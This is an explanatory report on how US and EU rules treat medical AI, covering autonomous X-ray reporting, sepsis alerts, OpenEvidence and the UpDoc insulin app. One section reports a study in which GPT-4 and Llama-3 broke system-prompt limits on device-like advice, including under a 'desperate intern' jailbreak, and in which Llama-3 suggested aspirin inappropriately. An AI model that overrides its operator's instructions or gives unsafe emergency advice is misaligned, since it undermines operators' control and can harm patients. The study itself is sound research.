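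Whether one in 400 is acceptable depends on how often radiologists make equally serious errors. In the second Danish study, the AI had fewer critical misses than the original reports, but its mistakes were more severe on average. Plesner thought the AI's mistakes were more severe probably because radiologists consider the patient's situation and the AI doesn't. He concluded that software that automatically issues normal reports has to be more sensitive than a radiologist.

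A patient with a normal chest X-ray may also need further tests. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear. A radiologist who reads the request can say so in the report.

None of these studies followed patients whose X-rays no radiologist had read. Once a hospital's radiologists stop reading the films that software clears, the hospital can no longer find errors in the usual way, by comparing one reader's report with another's. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared films. But if one in 400 contains a serious miss, more than a third of random samples of 400 would include no misses, so a hospital would need to sample thousands of films to estimate the rate well.

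### From certification to use

In 2022, ChestLink became the first product to receive a European CE mark for autonomous chest X-ray reporting, which allows its maker to sell it throughout the European Union. ChestLink is in class IIb, the second-highest of four risk classes, so an independent certification organisation called a notified body had to assess it. The evidence behind its certification is harder to examine than the evidence for ContaCT, because EU law requires a public summary of clinical evidence only for implants and class III devices.

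ChestLink works best on healthy people, and its known deployments suit that. The Kaunas City Polyclinic in Lithuania uses it in preventive check-ups for employees, drivers and people going to work abroad, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*. The clinic performs 110,000 chest X-rays a year, not all of them for check-ups. In 2026 the medical imaging company Sectra bought Oxipit, whose flagship product is ChestLink, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*.

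Breast screening now has a similar system. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara (2026) announced a class IIb certificate for its software. Constantin (2026) reports in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that the software clears obviously normal mammograms with no radiologist reading them.

National law can bar a hospital from using a product autonomously even if the product has a CE mark. According to Nash and colleagues, UK regulations on medical radiation require a human to sign off each report, which makes autonomous reporting illegal there. They also cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

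### Europe's rules on software and oversight

The EU has no equivalent of the US exemption for reviewable decision support. Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation puts software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, even if a clinician reviews every result. The software moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The kidney-disease program that the FDA treats as exempt would therefore almost certainly need a notified body's assessment in Europe. Because adding clinician review wouldn't remove that requirement, European makers have less regulatory incentive to include it.

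Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Medical AI that needs a notified body's assessment counts as high-risk. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The degree of oversight depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context, and Article 14 doesn't say that a clinician must check every result. A hospital using ChestLink might well comply if it audits a sample of the films the software clears and can switch the software off.

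The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties to medical devices only from August 2027, so neither ChestLink nor Vara's software had to meet them to get its certificate. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year. A month later it proposed changes to the Medical Device Regulation that would put some software in a lower class under Rule 11. The same proposal would move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where Article 14 does not apply directly. It would then be up to the Commission to add such requirements through device law.

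### How much the law explains

As of early December 2026, the FDA does not appear to have authorised any software that reports normal scans without a radiologist. Such a product could not use ContaCT as its predicate, because triage software may not take cases out of the queue. It would probably need its own De Novo decision, and IDx-DR shows that the FDA will grant one to an autonomous product with good enough evidence. The agency doesn't normally disclose pending or unsuccessful requests, so it's hard to tell whether it has turned such products down or nobody has applied.

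The US products closest to autonomous reporting still leave the final report to a radiologist. Aidoc is developing software that drafts preliminary chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings, and the FDA has given the software breakthrough device designation (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). Harrison.ai's drafting software has the same designation (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation gives a maker faster access to FDA reviewers but does not allow it to sell the product.

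ContaCT and ChestLink are poor evidence that US rules push makers towards triage and European rules allow autonomy, because the two products do different jobs. ContaCT's stroke alerts are useful only if they reach a doctor who can treat the patient, so it would have needed a specialist under any law. ChestLink is meant to save radiologists' time, and it would save much less if they still had to read every X-ray. The products also reached the market four years apart, in places with different ways of paying for care.

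Harrison.ai is a slightly better comparison because it sells related software in both markets. The FDA cleared its Annalise Enterprise as triage software in March 2026. In Britain, Storey and colleagues tested Annalise CXR as a way to set normal films aside, but they suggested only that radiologists could read those films later. UK law also requires a human to sign the report.

The company blames regulation for the slow adoption of radiology AI in the United States. In *Closing the AI innovation gap*, it says that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks there, far less than is routine in Europe. The company was defending its own petition when it wrote this. Payment could explain part of the gap, since the American College of Radiology points out that US practices receive no dedicated payment for checking and monitoring such software.

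Legal permission doesn't guarantee demand for autonomy either. In March 2026 the German Medical Institute in Cyprus, an EU country, chose Oxipit after comparing three companies' products on more than 700 cases. According to Oxipit (2026), the institute wanted software for detection, triage and drafting reports that its doctors would complete.

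## Sepsis alerts: when there is no time to review

ContaCT's stroke alert software analyses a scan, which would make it a device even if no one had to act on the alert quickly. Software that warns of sepsis often needs no images and can work from ordinary entries in a patient's record, such as temperature, blood pressure and white blood cell count. A nurse or doctor receives the warning and decides what to do. The FDA treats sepsis alarms as devices because they are specific and urgent, even though they sound like the assistive software Congress meant to exempt.

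*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay in sepsis treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Hospitals had been using sepsis alerts for years before the FDA set out this position in 2022, and the FDA has apparently never reviewed the Epic Sepsis Model, one of the most widely used.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells electronic health records software to hospitals. In 2018 it released a sepsis model that worked inside those records and gave each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to a passage quoted in the American Council on Science and Health's *Unregulated Algorithms in Healthcare*, such algorithms spread because of easy integration with the records and "loose federal regulations". It was unclear at the time whether the law required FDA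 review. An article excerpted in Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Software to Predict Risk of Sepsis, Stroke* says some predictive tools were in a grey area until the 2022 guidance.

The best-known independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), came three years after the release. It examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or 7%. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

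At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about one in eight flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis. The model also added little to what doctors were already doing, as it identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospitalisations it flagged.

Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes (Medical Xpress, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, 2021). He thought that definition was imprecise and called for more oversight of clinical software. The disagreement is a good argument for review before sale, because a model's accuracy depends heavily on what counts as a case and when it began, and no regulator had required Epic to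 justify its definition.

Timing was also a problem because the first version of the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 hospitalised adults in which the model looked accurate partly because it drew on tests and treatments that clinicians order once they suspect sepsis. A doctor who reviewed the basis for such an alert might well find it convincing because some of the evidence came from their own orders.

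Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs for the first version ranging from 0.47 (worse than chance) to 0.83. A study of nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model performed worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

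Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a more flexible machine-learning method and a clinical definition of sepsis, and it can be trained on each hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one.

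The new version still produces many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, a hospital would get 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed in the following 12 hours. The 60% figure excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the model can't score them reliably. At Michigan these were 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of the cases there.

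### A sepsis test that the doctor orders

The FDA authorised its first sepsis software on April 2, 2024, when it granted a De Novo request for Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the Chicago company Prenosis. The decision took almost 11 months, compared with 89 days for IDx-DR.

ImmunoScore combines up to 22 facts about a patient: age, six vital signs and 15 blood measurements. Twelve are compulsory, including procalcitonin and C-reactive protein, two markers of inflammation that hospitals don't routinely measure. The software can estimate the other ten if they are missing. If the compulsory results haven't arrived after three and a half hours, it gives no score.

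The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* (2024), describes a validation study of 746 patients at three hospitals that had not supplied the training data. The researchers ran the software on stored data and blood samples, and three physicians decided from each patient's records whether the patient had sepsis. The software's AUC was 0.81. The table covers the 698 patients the software placed in a category.

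| Risk category | Patients | Patients with sepsis within 24 hours | Deaths in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 232 | 7 (3%) | 0 |
| Medium | 157 | 20 (13%) | 3 |
| High | 276 | 101 (37%) | 24 |
| Very high | 33 | 23 (70%) | 6 |

The seven septic patients in the low category worried the FDA, because a reassuring score could delay treatment. The agency looked at what happened to them and to the 20 septic patients in the medium category. One of these 27 died, compared with 21 of all 164 septic patients, so the patients the software missed were mostly milder cases. That is some comfort, but 27 patients is a small sample.

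ImmunoScore's screen shows the doctor which measurements raised the patient's score, which lowered it and which were unavailable, and links to an explanation of how Prenosis developed and tested the algorithm. This is close to what the FDA asks for under the independent-review criterion, but it doesn't exempt ImmunoScore. In its order, the FDA (2024) made information for interpreting the output a special control for every device of this type.

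The order also lists overreliance on the device as a risk. Makers must show that users can operate the software safely and interpret its results correctly, but the order doesn't specifically require them to test how many wrong scores clinicians catch. Makers must also monitor performance after sale and tell users what they find, which would have helped hospitals using Epic's first version.

ImmunoScore is authorised only for patients whose clinician already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture. It then gives a single result, like a laboratory test, and its labelling rules out continuous monitoring and alerts. It therefore can't flag patients nobody is worried about, which is what hospitals use Epic's model for.

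### The first cleared monitor

Two years later, on April 30, 2026, the FDA cleared a product that does that job, Bayesian Health's Sepsis Flagging Device, through the 510(k) route with ImmunoScore as the predicate. It appears to be the only sepsis software the agency has authorised since ImmunoScore. The device monitors adults throughout a hospital stay, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis, and uses 115 inputs to decide when to display "Sepsis Risk High". The FDA accepted that continuous monitoring of all adult patients raised no different safety questions from a single test on patients already suspected of having sepsis. That seems generous, since a monitor can interrupt staff about thousands of patients for whom nobody would have ordered a test.

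The clearance summary in Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026) reports a study of 7,732 visits to four hospitals. The software flagged 185 of the 233 sepsis cases, or 79.4%. The company missed its own goal of showing that the true figure was above 80%, but the FDA cleared the product based on its overall performance. Of the 1,895 flags, 11.7% were correct.

| | Epic version 1, Michigan | Epic version 2, four health systems | Bayesian Health, four hospitals |
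|---|---|---|---|
| FDA authorisation | None known | None known | April 2026 |
| Visits with sepsis | 7% | 1.8% to 6.4% | 3% |
| Sepsis cases flagged | 33% | 60%, set by the researchers | 79% |
| Flagged visits that involved sepsis | 12% | 13% to 26% | 19% |

The last column is less impressive than it looks because Bayesian Health counted any flag within 24 hours of onset, before or after, so some of its successes may have come too late to be a warning. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores that came before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. The figures can't show that the cleared product is better than Epic's second version, but they suggest that FDA review doesn't get rid of false alarms, since about four in five flagged visits involved no sepsis. Review added a study with a preset goal, a published failure to meet it, and a plan for monitoring the product in use.

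### Devices that nobody has stopped

If sepsis alarms are devices, hospitals across the US have been using unauthorised ones. In *Strengthening the use of artificial intelligence within healthcare delivery organizations*, Sendak, Liu and colleagues (2024) described this as a dilemma between patient safety and compliance for 6,129 hospitals. They found no public record of the FDA taking enforcement action against a hospital for using an uncleared sepsis tool, or of a hospital switching one off over compliance concerns. The FDA may have raised the matter privately with companies.

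Little seems to have changed since. Epic's model was running in hundreds of hospitals in August 2025. According to epocrates, Suchi Saria, the Johns Hopkins professor whose research led to Bayesian Health's product, said in May 2026 that no other cleared test or device monitors for sepsis before a clinician suspects it. If she is right, every other continuous sepsis monitor in use lacks clearance for that purpose.

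Hospitals and sepsis alarm makers are relying on the FDA's inaction, which the agency could end without changing any rule. The FDA has announced no formal policy of enforcement discretion for these alarms, and its 2026 policy on single recommendations doesn't cover urgent software.

The FDA has reasons to hesitate. Switching off hundreds of hospitals' alerts at once could hurt patients, and the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which writes international treatment guidelines, strongly recommends screening hospital patients for sepsis. Until 2024, hospitals also had no authorised product to switch to. That reason is weaker now that the agency has cleared a continuous monitor, which later makers may be able to use as a predicate when seeking clearance for their own products.

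It is also unclear whom the FDA would act against. Makers of health record software had already complained that hospitals configure their own alerts. Their point applies even more to the second version of Epic's model, which all four health systems in the 2026 study trained on their own patients. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one system to 37 at another. Epic supplies the method, but each hospital ends up with a somewhat different product. Epic's public dispute with the Michigan researchers was about accuracy and definitions, and it did not settle who must answer to the FDA.

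### How much time is there?

Some sepsis alerts leave clinicians no time to examine the reasoning behind them. At Oregon Health & Science University, a quarter of the correct warnings from the second version of Epic's sepsis model came practically no earlier than the doctors' own first orders for antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test.

But the median lead time there was 3.4 hours, and at Michigan it was 7.1. A nurse can check a patient in minutes, and a doctor with several hours can read the chart, repeat a blood test and decide that the alert is wrong. So the same program produces some alerts that leave time for review and some that don't. The person receiving an alert can't tell which kind it is, which is an argument for treating the whole product as urgent.

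Missed cases are a better reason for testing these products before sale, because only a study that looks for them can find them. A clinician can review an alert, even in a hurry, but has nothing to review when the software doesn't send one. Epic's first version sent no alert in two-thirds of the sepsis cases at Michigan, and more time to read alerts would not have helped those patients.

Requiring such a study can harm patients if it keeps a good alert out of hospitals. Saria argues that lead time improves outcomes in sepsis, and that the condition may have been developing for hours or days before a clinician suspects it. She has an obvious interest in the product, but the argument is sound if the alert prompts earlier treatment. How much patients lose by waiting depends on the alert. Strict enforcement in 2018 would have delayed Epic's first version, and the Michigan results suggest that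 patients there would have lost little. Patients might have lost more from a delay to the second version, although Wong, Currey and colleagues did not measure that version's effect on deaths.

Uneven enforcement also puts companies that seek clearance at a disadvantage. Prenosis and Bayesian Health paid for studies and went through review, while hospitals could turn on Epic's model in the record systems they already had. Medicare partly offsets this disadvantage by letting hospitals that use Bayesian Health's product apply for an add-on payment for new technology. That gives makers a reason to seek clearance even if the FDA never pursues those that don't.

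A maker could also try to avoid the urgent category by describing its software differently. It might replace the alarm with a list of patients at raised risk of developing sepsis at some point during their stay. The statistics would improve, because Epic's second version needs only four to eight alerts per case when the prediction period is the whole stay. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest using whole-stay predictions for a watchlist, and the idea has clinical merit.

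The new description probably wouldn't make the software exempt. A score that updates every 15 minutes looks like a tool for prompt action, however it is labelled. Software that analyses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings would also remain a device because of its inputs. Prenosis took ImmunoScore through full review, and the device type that the FDA created for it expressly allows alarms, so it isn't an example of a maker avoiding alarms for regulatory reasons. Makers have had little need to disguise alarms as something else, because unreviewed ones still run openly in hundreds of hospitals.

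## Language models that advise doctors and one that talks to patients

Sepsis alerts fail the independent-review criterion because clinicians have too little time to check them. A doctor who asks a language model a question usually has time to check the answer, but may struggle to find out what it is based on. A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and uses them to generate new text.

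Developers have adapted language models to the FDA's rules in two ways. Assistants for clinicians, such as OpenEvidence, cite sources and leave the decision to the doctor. UpDoc, a diabetes app that the FDA cleared on December 23, 2025, talks with patients about their insulin, but a fixed algorithm calculates the dose from a plan that a clinician set up.

### An assistant that cites its sources

OpenEvidence answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that two-thirds of US doctors use it and that the company recently reached a valuation of $15 billion. The company says over 40% of US physicians consult it daily, a figure that appears in the systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*. Only health professionals may use the service, which matters because the exemption doesn't cover software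 for patients.

OpenEvidence's software uses retrieval-augmented generation, as CORA did in the dermatology experiment. It finds relevant passages in a collection of sources, and a language model then writes an answer that cites them. On its app store page, the company describes the product as clinical decision support and promises that every answer is "sourced, cited, and grounded" in peer-reviewed literature.

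The FDA does not appear to have announced whether it considers OpenEvidence a device, and the company doesn't have to ask. The service could plausibly claim the exemption when it answers non-urgent questions from published literature. The FDA gives the example of software that matches a patient's details to peer-reviewed publications on related topics, which is exempt if it also meets the independent-review criterion. But as Covington points out, the guidance doesn't address chatbots for clinicians, so the claim depends largely on whether citations are enough to let a doctor review the basis for an answer.

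They supply part of what the FDA recommends. In the agency's example of an exempt program that ranks cancer drugs, the doctor can see how the maker selected the studies and read a brief summary of each study's strength, including the number of patients and whether it was randomised. OpenEvidence added a comparable feature, EvidenceGrade, in July 2026. It rates the cited literature with GRADE, a standard method for judging how far to trust medical evidence, according to Pennic (2026), in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*. The rating can show a doctor that the evidence is weak, but even a strong study may not support the sentence that cites it.

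### Is the cited source the real basis?

The kidney-disease program in the FDA's guidance applies a practice guideline, so the guideline it cites is also the reason for its output. A language model's citations are less closely tied to its answers. The review *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* describes these models' outputs as probabilistic and derived from associations in the training data. Retrieval gives the model extra text, but the model keeps what it learned in training, so it may produce an answer mainly from its training and attach a passage that happens to agree.

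A doctor who asks a factual question, such as whether a drug is safe in pregnancy, may be able to settle it by reading the cited study, however the model arrived at its answer. A judgement is harder to check. If the model recommends one of four blood pressure drugs for a particular patient and cites a trial of each, the doctor can confirm every cited fact and still not know why the model recommended that drug, or whether it left out a fifth trial that favoured a different one.

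The statute requires that clinicians be able to review "the basis" for a recommendation, which could mean the evidence that justifies it or the process that produced it. The two are the same in a program that applies a guideline, but the FDA doesn't specify in its guidance which one clinicians must be able to review when they differ. The agency recommends that a program's inputs "do not omit material information", but a clinician can't tell from a list of citations what is missing from it.

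A maker could measure how closely its model's answers depend on their sources by removing the key passage, or replacing it with one that reaches the opposite conclusion, and asking the question again. If the answer stayed the same, the passage was probably not the basis for it. The FDA doesn't recommend such a test.

Citations are even less adequate when the software reads the patient's record. On December 3, 2026, OpenEvidence announced that any US hospital could connect the service to its electronic records for free (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). At Cedars-Sinai, which already had the connection, over 60% of queries drew on the record six months after launch (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System and Practice*). The software can, for example, take account of several years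 of blood pressure readings or find cancer trials that are enrolling.

The FDA recommends giving doctors patient-specific details, such as which entries in the record the model used and which expected ones were missing. A doctor needs these details, rather than a journal citation, to notice that the model has overlooked an allergy in an old letter.

Some doctors treat a model's answer as something to check. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, participants typically described forming their own view first and using a language model to verify or challenge it. One said they were inspired by the model but not persuaded. These are the trainees' own accounts, and the CORA experiment showed that doctors who read the cited passages can still mistake an irrelevant one for support.

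*OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company's Darwin model became the first to score 100% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of medical licensing exams. This is OpenEvidence's best-known test result, but it measures the model's knowledge and not its users' performance. Exam questions, like the written cases in the experiments with clinicians, are also tidier than a real patient's record. The systematic review described the evidence on OpenEvidence as heterogeneous, but it covered studies only up to January 2026, before Darwin's result and the nationwide offer of record integration.

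The company also emphasises that it does not give medical advice and that users should verify its outputs, according to UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence*. This disclaimer can't determine the product's regulatory status, because the company markets it to doctors as clinical decision support.

### Telling a model to stay within the exemption

A user can ask a chatbot about cholesterol drugs or about a cardiac arrest, but the exemption can cover only the cholesterol question. One way to keep a model within the exemption could be to instruct it not to give advice that falls outside it. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested this approach in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, using two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3.

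In the prompt, they told the model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office and that the FDA had not authorised it. They said it could therefore only support or provide recommendations to a health professional, and could not replace or direct the professional's judgement. They also explained that a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction would break these rules, especially in an urgent case.

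The researchers then made three requests in each of five specialties. They asked for advice on preventive care for an imaginary patient, then for help with an emergency: a cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke or an opioid overdose. Finally, they posed as a desperate intern who didn't know what to do. They ran each sequence five times, so each model gave 25 responses to each type of request. They also repeated the experiment with a longer prompt that included 48 examples of device and non-device software, copied from the FDA's 2022 guidance.

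| Share of final responses that were device-like | GPT-4, rules only | GPT-4, with 48 examples | Llama-3, rules only | Llama-3, with 48 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Desperate intern | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

Both models followed the rules on preventive care, although Llama-3 began four answers with device-like advice and then replaced it with a refusal. In emergencies, GPT-4 broke the rules every time. The 48 examples did not change how often either model broke the rules overall. The intern's plea was meant as a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its instructions, but GPT-4 broke the rules even without it.

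These results don't show that either model was legally a device. Weissman and colleagues classified the models' output without considering intended use, and most makers of general-purpose models disclaim medical use. The prompt left out the independent-review criterion, so the experiment can't show whether the models would have given doctors a basis for checking the advice. The FDA has since relaxed its policy on single recommendations, but not for urgent decisions, so advice on these emergencies would still fall outside the exemption.

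Breaking the rules was often right for the patient. Some of the advice, such as giving naloxone for an opioid overdose, was what any bystander should do, and a model that followed its instructions would have withheld it. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. That is hard to reconcile with their own examples, in which Llama-3 suggested aspirin for the allergic reaction, the stroke and the overdose. Aspirin treats neither an allergic reaction nor an overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

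The researchers used 2024 versions of both models, and current models may well follow such instructions more closely. A maker could screen questions with separate software instead of relying on a prompt. But that software would have to recognise urgency from a few typed words, and a doctor who asks about chest pain may be treating a patient or preparing a lecture.

Weissman and colleagues suggest that the FDA may need a way to authorise "generalized" decision support, since it usually authorises devices for specific uses. They also discuss a firm-based approach, in which the regulator would vet the company instead of each product. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows the best way to test the safety of software with such a broad range of uses.

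Members of the public increasingly use general-purpose chatbots for health decisions, although the makers advise against it, according to the review *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Martin and Peile (2026) argue in *AI in Medicine* that ChatGPT Health is an unregulated medical device because its intended use includes diagnosing symptoms and referring users for care.

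In a newer trial, people who used one of three chatbots identified relevant conditions in about a third of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44%, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*. They did no better than a control group that could use any other resource, such as an internet search. The trial used older models, but those models did far better on the same cases without a human user, so much of the problem lay in how people and chatbots communicated.

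### How UpDoc divides the work

UpDoc could not have used the exemption, because its advice goes to patients. The FDA's list of devices includes a program that helps a diabetic patient calculate an insulin dose before a meal, a decision the agency also considers time-critical. UpDoc is also autonomous, since no clinician reviews each new dose.

Many people with type 2 diabetes start on a low dose of insulin and raise it in steps until their blood glucose reaches a target, a process called titration. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, while too much can push it dangerously low. UpDoc, which is available only by prescription, manages titration between appointments for adults with type 2 diabetes.

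Two public documents cover the device. FDA (2025) contains the clearance letter and the company's summary of its submission. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes the agency's review. The system has four main parts.

| Part | Role |
|---|---|
| Provider Portal | The clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target, the adjustment rule and the response to symptoms |
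| Patient App | The patient reports glucose readings, meals, doses taken and symptoms, and receives instructions |
| UpDoc Agent | Converses with the patient by voice or text to collect the reports and deliver the instructions |
| Clinical Service | Apparently applies the clinician's rule to calculate the dose |

The documents confirm that UpDoc calculates doses from the clinician's settings, but they don't specify what each cloud service does. The table's division of tasks follows *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance.

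UpDoc doesn't diagnose symptoms. If the patient reports a symptom that the clinician's plan covers, the software may change the dose, or lock and tell the patient to seek medical attention. If the plan doesn't cover the symptom, the software always locks. It can also tell a patient with low glucose to eat something sweet.

### One titration step

An example shows where the language model could cause harm. Suppose a clinician starts a patient on 20 units of long-acting insulin a night and sets a pre-breakfast glucose target of 80 to 130 mg/dL. Every three days, the software averages the last three readings. It adds 2 units if the average is above 130, or 4 units if it is above 180. If a reading is below 70, it cuts the dose by 4 units. The maximum dose is 40 units, and no single change may exceed 20%, UpDoc's default limit.

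The patient reports readings of 162, 171 and 156 and no symptoms. The average is 163, so the dose rises by 2 units, or 10%, to 22. The language model does none of this arithmetic. The agent then tells the patient the new dose.

If the agent records the 156 as 256, the average becomes 196 and the dose rises to 24 units, the 20% limit. The patient takes 2 units more than the clinician's rule called for. If a similar error happened at every step, five increases would bring the dose to the 40-unit maximum, unless a low reading or a reported symptom interrupted them.

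A missed symptom could be worse. Suppose the patient mentions waking up sweaty and shaking, which can be a sign of low glucose, and the agent records no symptoms. The software should have followed the clinician's instructions for that symptom or locked, but it raises the dose to 22 units. The limits on dose changes can't catch this mistake, because 22 units is the correct result for the information the software received.

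Innolitics points to the same weakness, that the model might extract the wrong facts from the conversation or send them to the wrong place. Connecting a glucose meter keeps the model from mishearing readings, but the patient still has to describe symptoms in the conversation.

### The evidence behind the clearance

UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, an insulin dose calculator made by Hygieia. Both products adjust insulin for people with type 2 diabetes, according to a plan that a clinician sets up. The FDA put both in its product category for drug dose calculators, which falls under a regulation for devices that predict lung function. According to Innolitics, that regulation has no detailed special controls like those the FDA wrote for IDx-DR.

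| | UpDoc | d-Nav |
|---|---|---|
| How patients enter data | Keypad, chat, voice or a connected device | Keypad or a connected meter |
| Symptoms | Can change the dose or lock the software | Not among the inputs |
| Largest single change | 20%, unless the clinician sets another limit | 20%, or just under 30% for increases in some plans |
| Dose increases | Every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin | At most once a week |
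| Dose decreases | Daily, but repeated decreases trigger a clinician's review | Daily |

UpDoc has more safeguards than d-Nav for symptoms and repeated decreases, but it can raise some doses more than twice as often, and a clinician can loosen its 20% limit. The FDA nevertheless cleared it without a clinical study, 85 days after receiving the submission.

The evidence consisted of software testing, cybersecurity testing and usability studies. In the usability studies, patients with varying experience of technology and diabetes carried out the critical tasks, as did clinicians. The FDA concluded that they could use the software without errors that would compromise safety or treatment. The public documents don't give the number of participants or how often the agent recorded something incorrectly.

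The FDA often clears AI devices without a clinical trial. Of 1,357 AI devices it had authorised, only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated using outcomes such as death or readmission (Shroff, 2026, *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*).

A randomised trial of an earlier system supports the general idea. Stanford researchers tested a voice-based assistant that managed insulin prescriptions and published the results in 2023. Patients who used it reached their optimal dose sooner, took their insulin more consistently and had better glucose control than those who received standard care, according to DHInsights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026). But the trial finished three months before UpDoc was founded, so it can't show how well the cleared product's conversations work.

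The FDA also approved a plan that lets UpDoc make certain changes without a new submission. The agency's review refers to six categories of change but lists five:

- Default values and clinical definitions, including the maximum dose that a clinician can set and which symptoms count as signs of low glucose.
- Newly approved insulins and updated dosing ranges.
- Extra dosing features, such as adjusting a dose for the carbohydrates in a meal.
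- The interface, including new languages such as Spanish and Mandarin.
- New ways of entering the same data.

Some of these changes could affect patients considerably. As a safeguard, every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose. The software must also pass all its automated tests, and data from a new source must exactly match manually entered values.

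### The language model that the FDA's documents don't mention

UpDoc announced the clearance on June 25, 2026, six months after the FDA's decision. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company calls the product the first cleared medical software to use patient-facing large language models. Neither FDA document mentions a language model. Both name the UpDoc Agent and describe voice and text conversation, which developers could also build with older technology.

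On the day of the announcement, Innolitics could not tell whether UpDoc meant the December clearance or a newer one. *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, from the law firm Steptoe, treats the announced product and the one cleared in December as the same, and describes a fixed dosing algorithm with a language model handling the conversation. Press reports in 2024 named GPT-4 and Google's MedLM among the models behind UpDoc's technology, but public records don't identify which model the cleared version uses. This missing detail may also explain why The Medical Futurist counted no generative AI among authorised devices nine months after the clearance.

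The FDA's reviewers may have seen much more than the agency published, but the published material leaves hospitals and patients unsure whether the FDA would review a replacement language model. The change plan doesn't list replacing the model as a permitted change, and UpDoc would first assess for itself whether switching to a newer one required a new submission. A model that is better at conversation could still be worse at recognising a patient's description of low glucose.

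### One approval for many doses

UpDoc's supporters see its design as a sound way to limit what a language model can do. The company's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, calls the product "clinical AI", not an "AI doctor". DHInsights reports that the Nixon Law Group sees the clearance as a possible "regulatory blueprint", because separating the conversation from the dosing decision makes the software easier to validate. Engineers can test a fixed dosing rule systematically, but they can't anticipate everything a patient might say to a chatbot.

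The approach also resembles ordinary care, in which doctors have long given patients written rules for adjusting their own insulin. Software is less likely than a tired patient to miscalculate the dose. The patient's next few glucose readings show whether the change went in the right direction.

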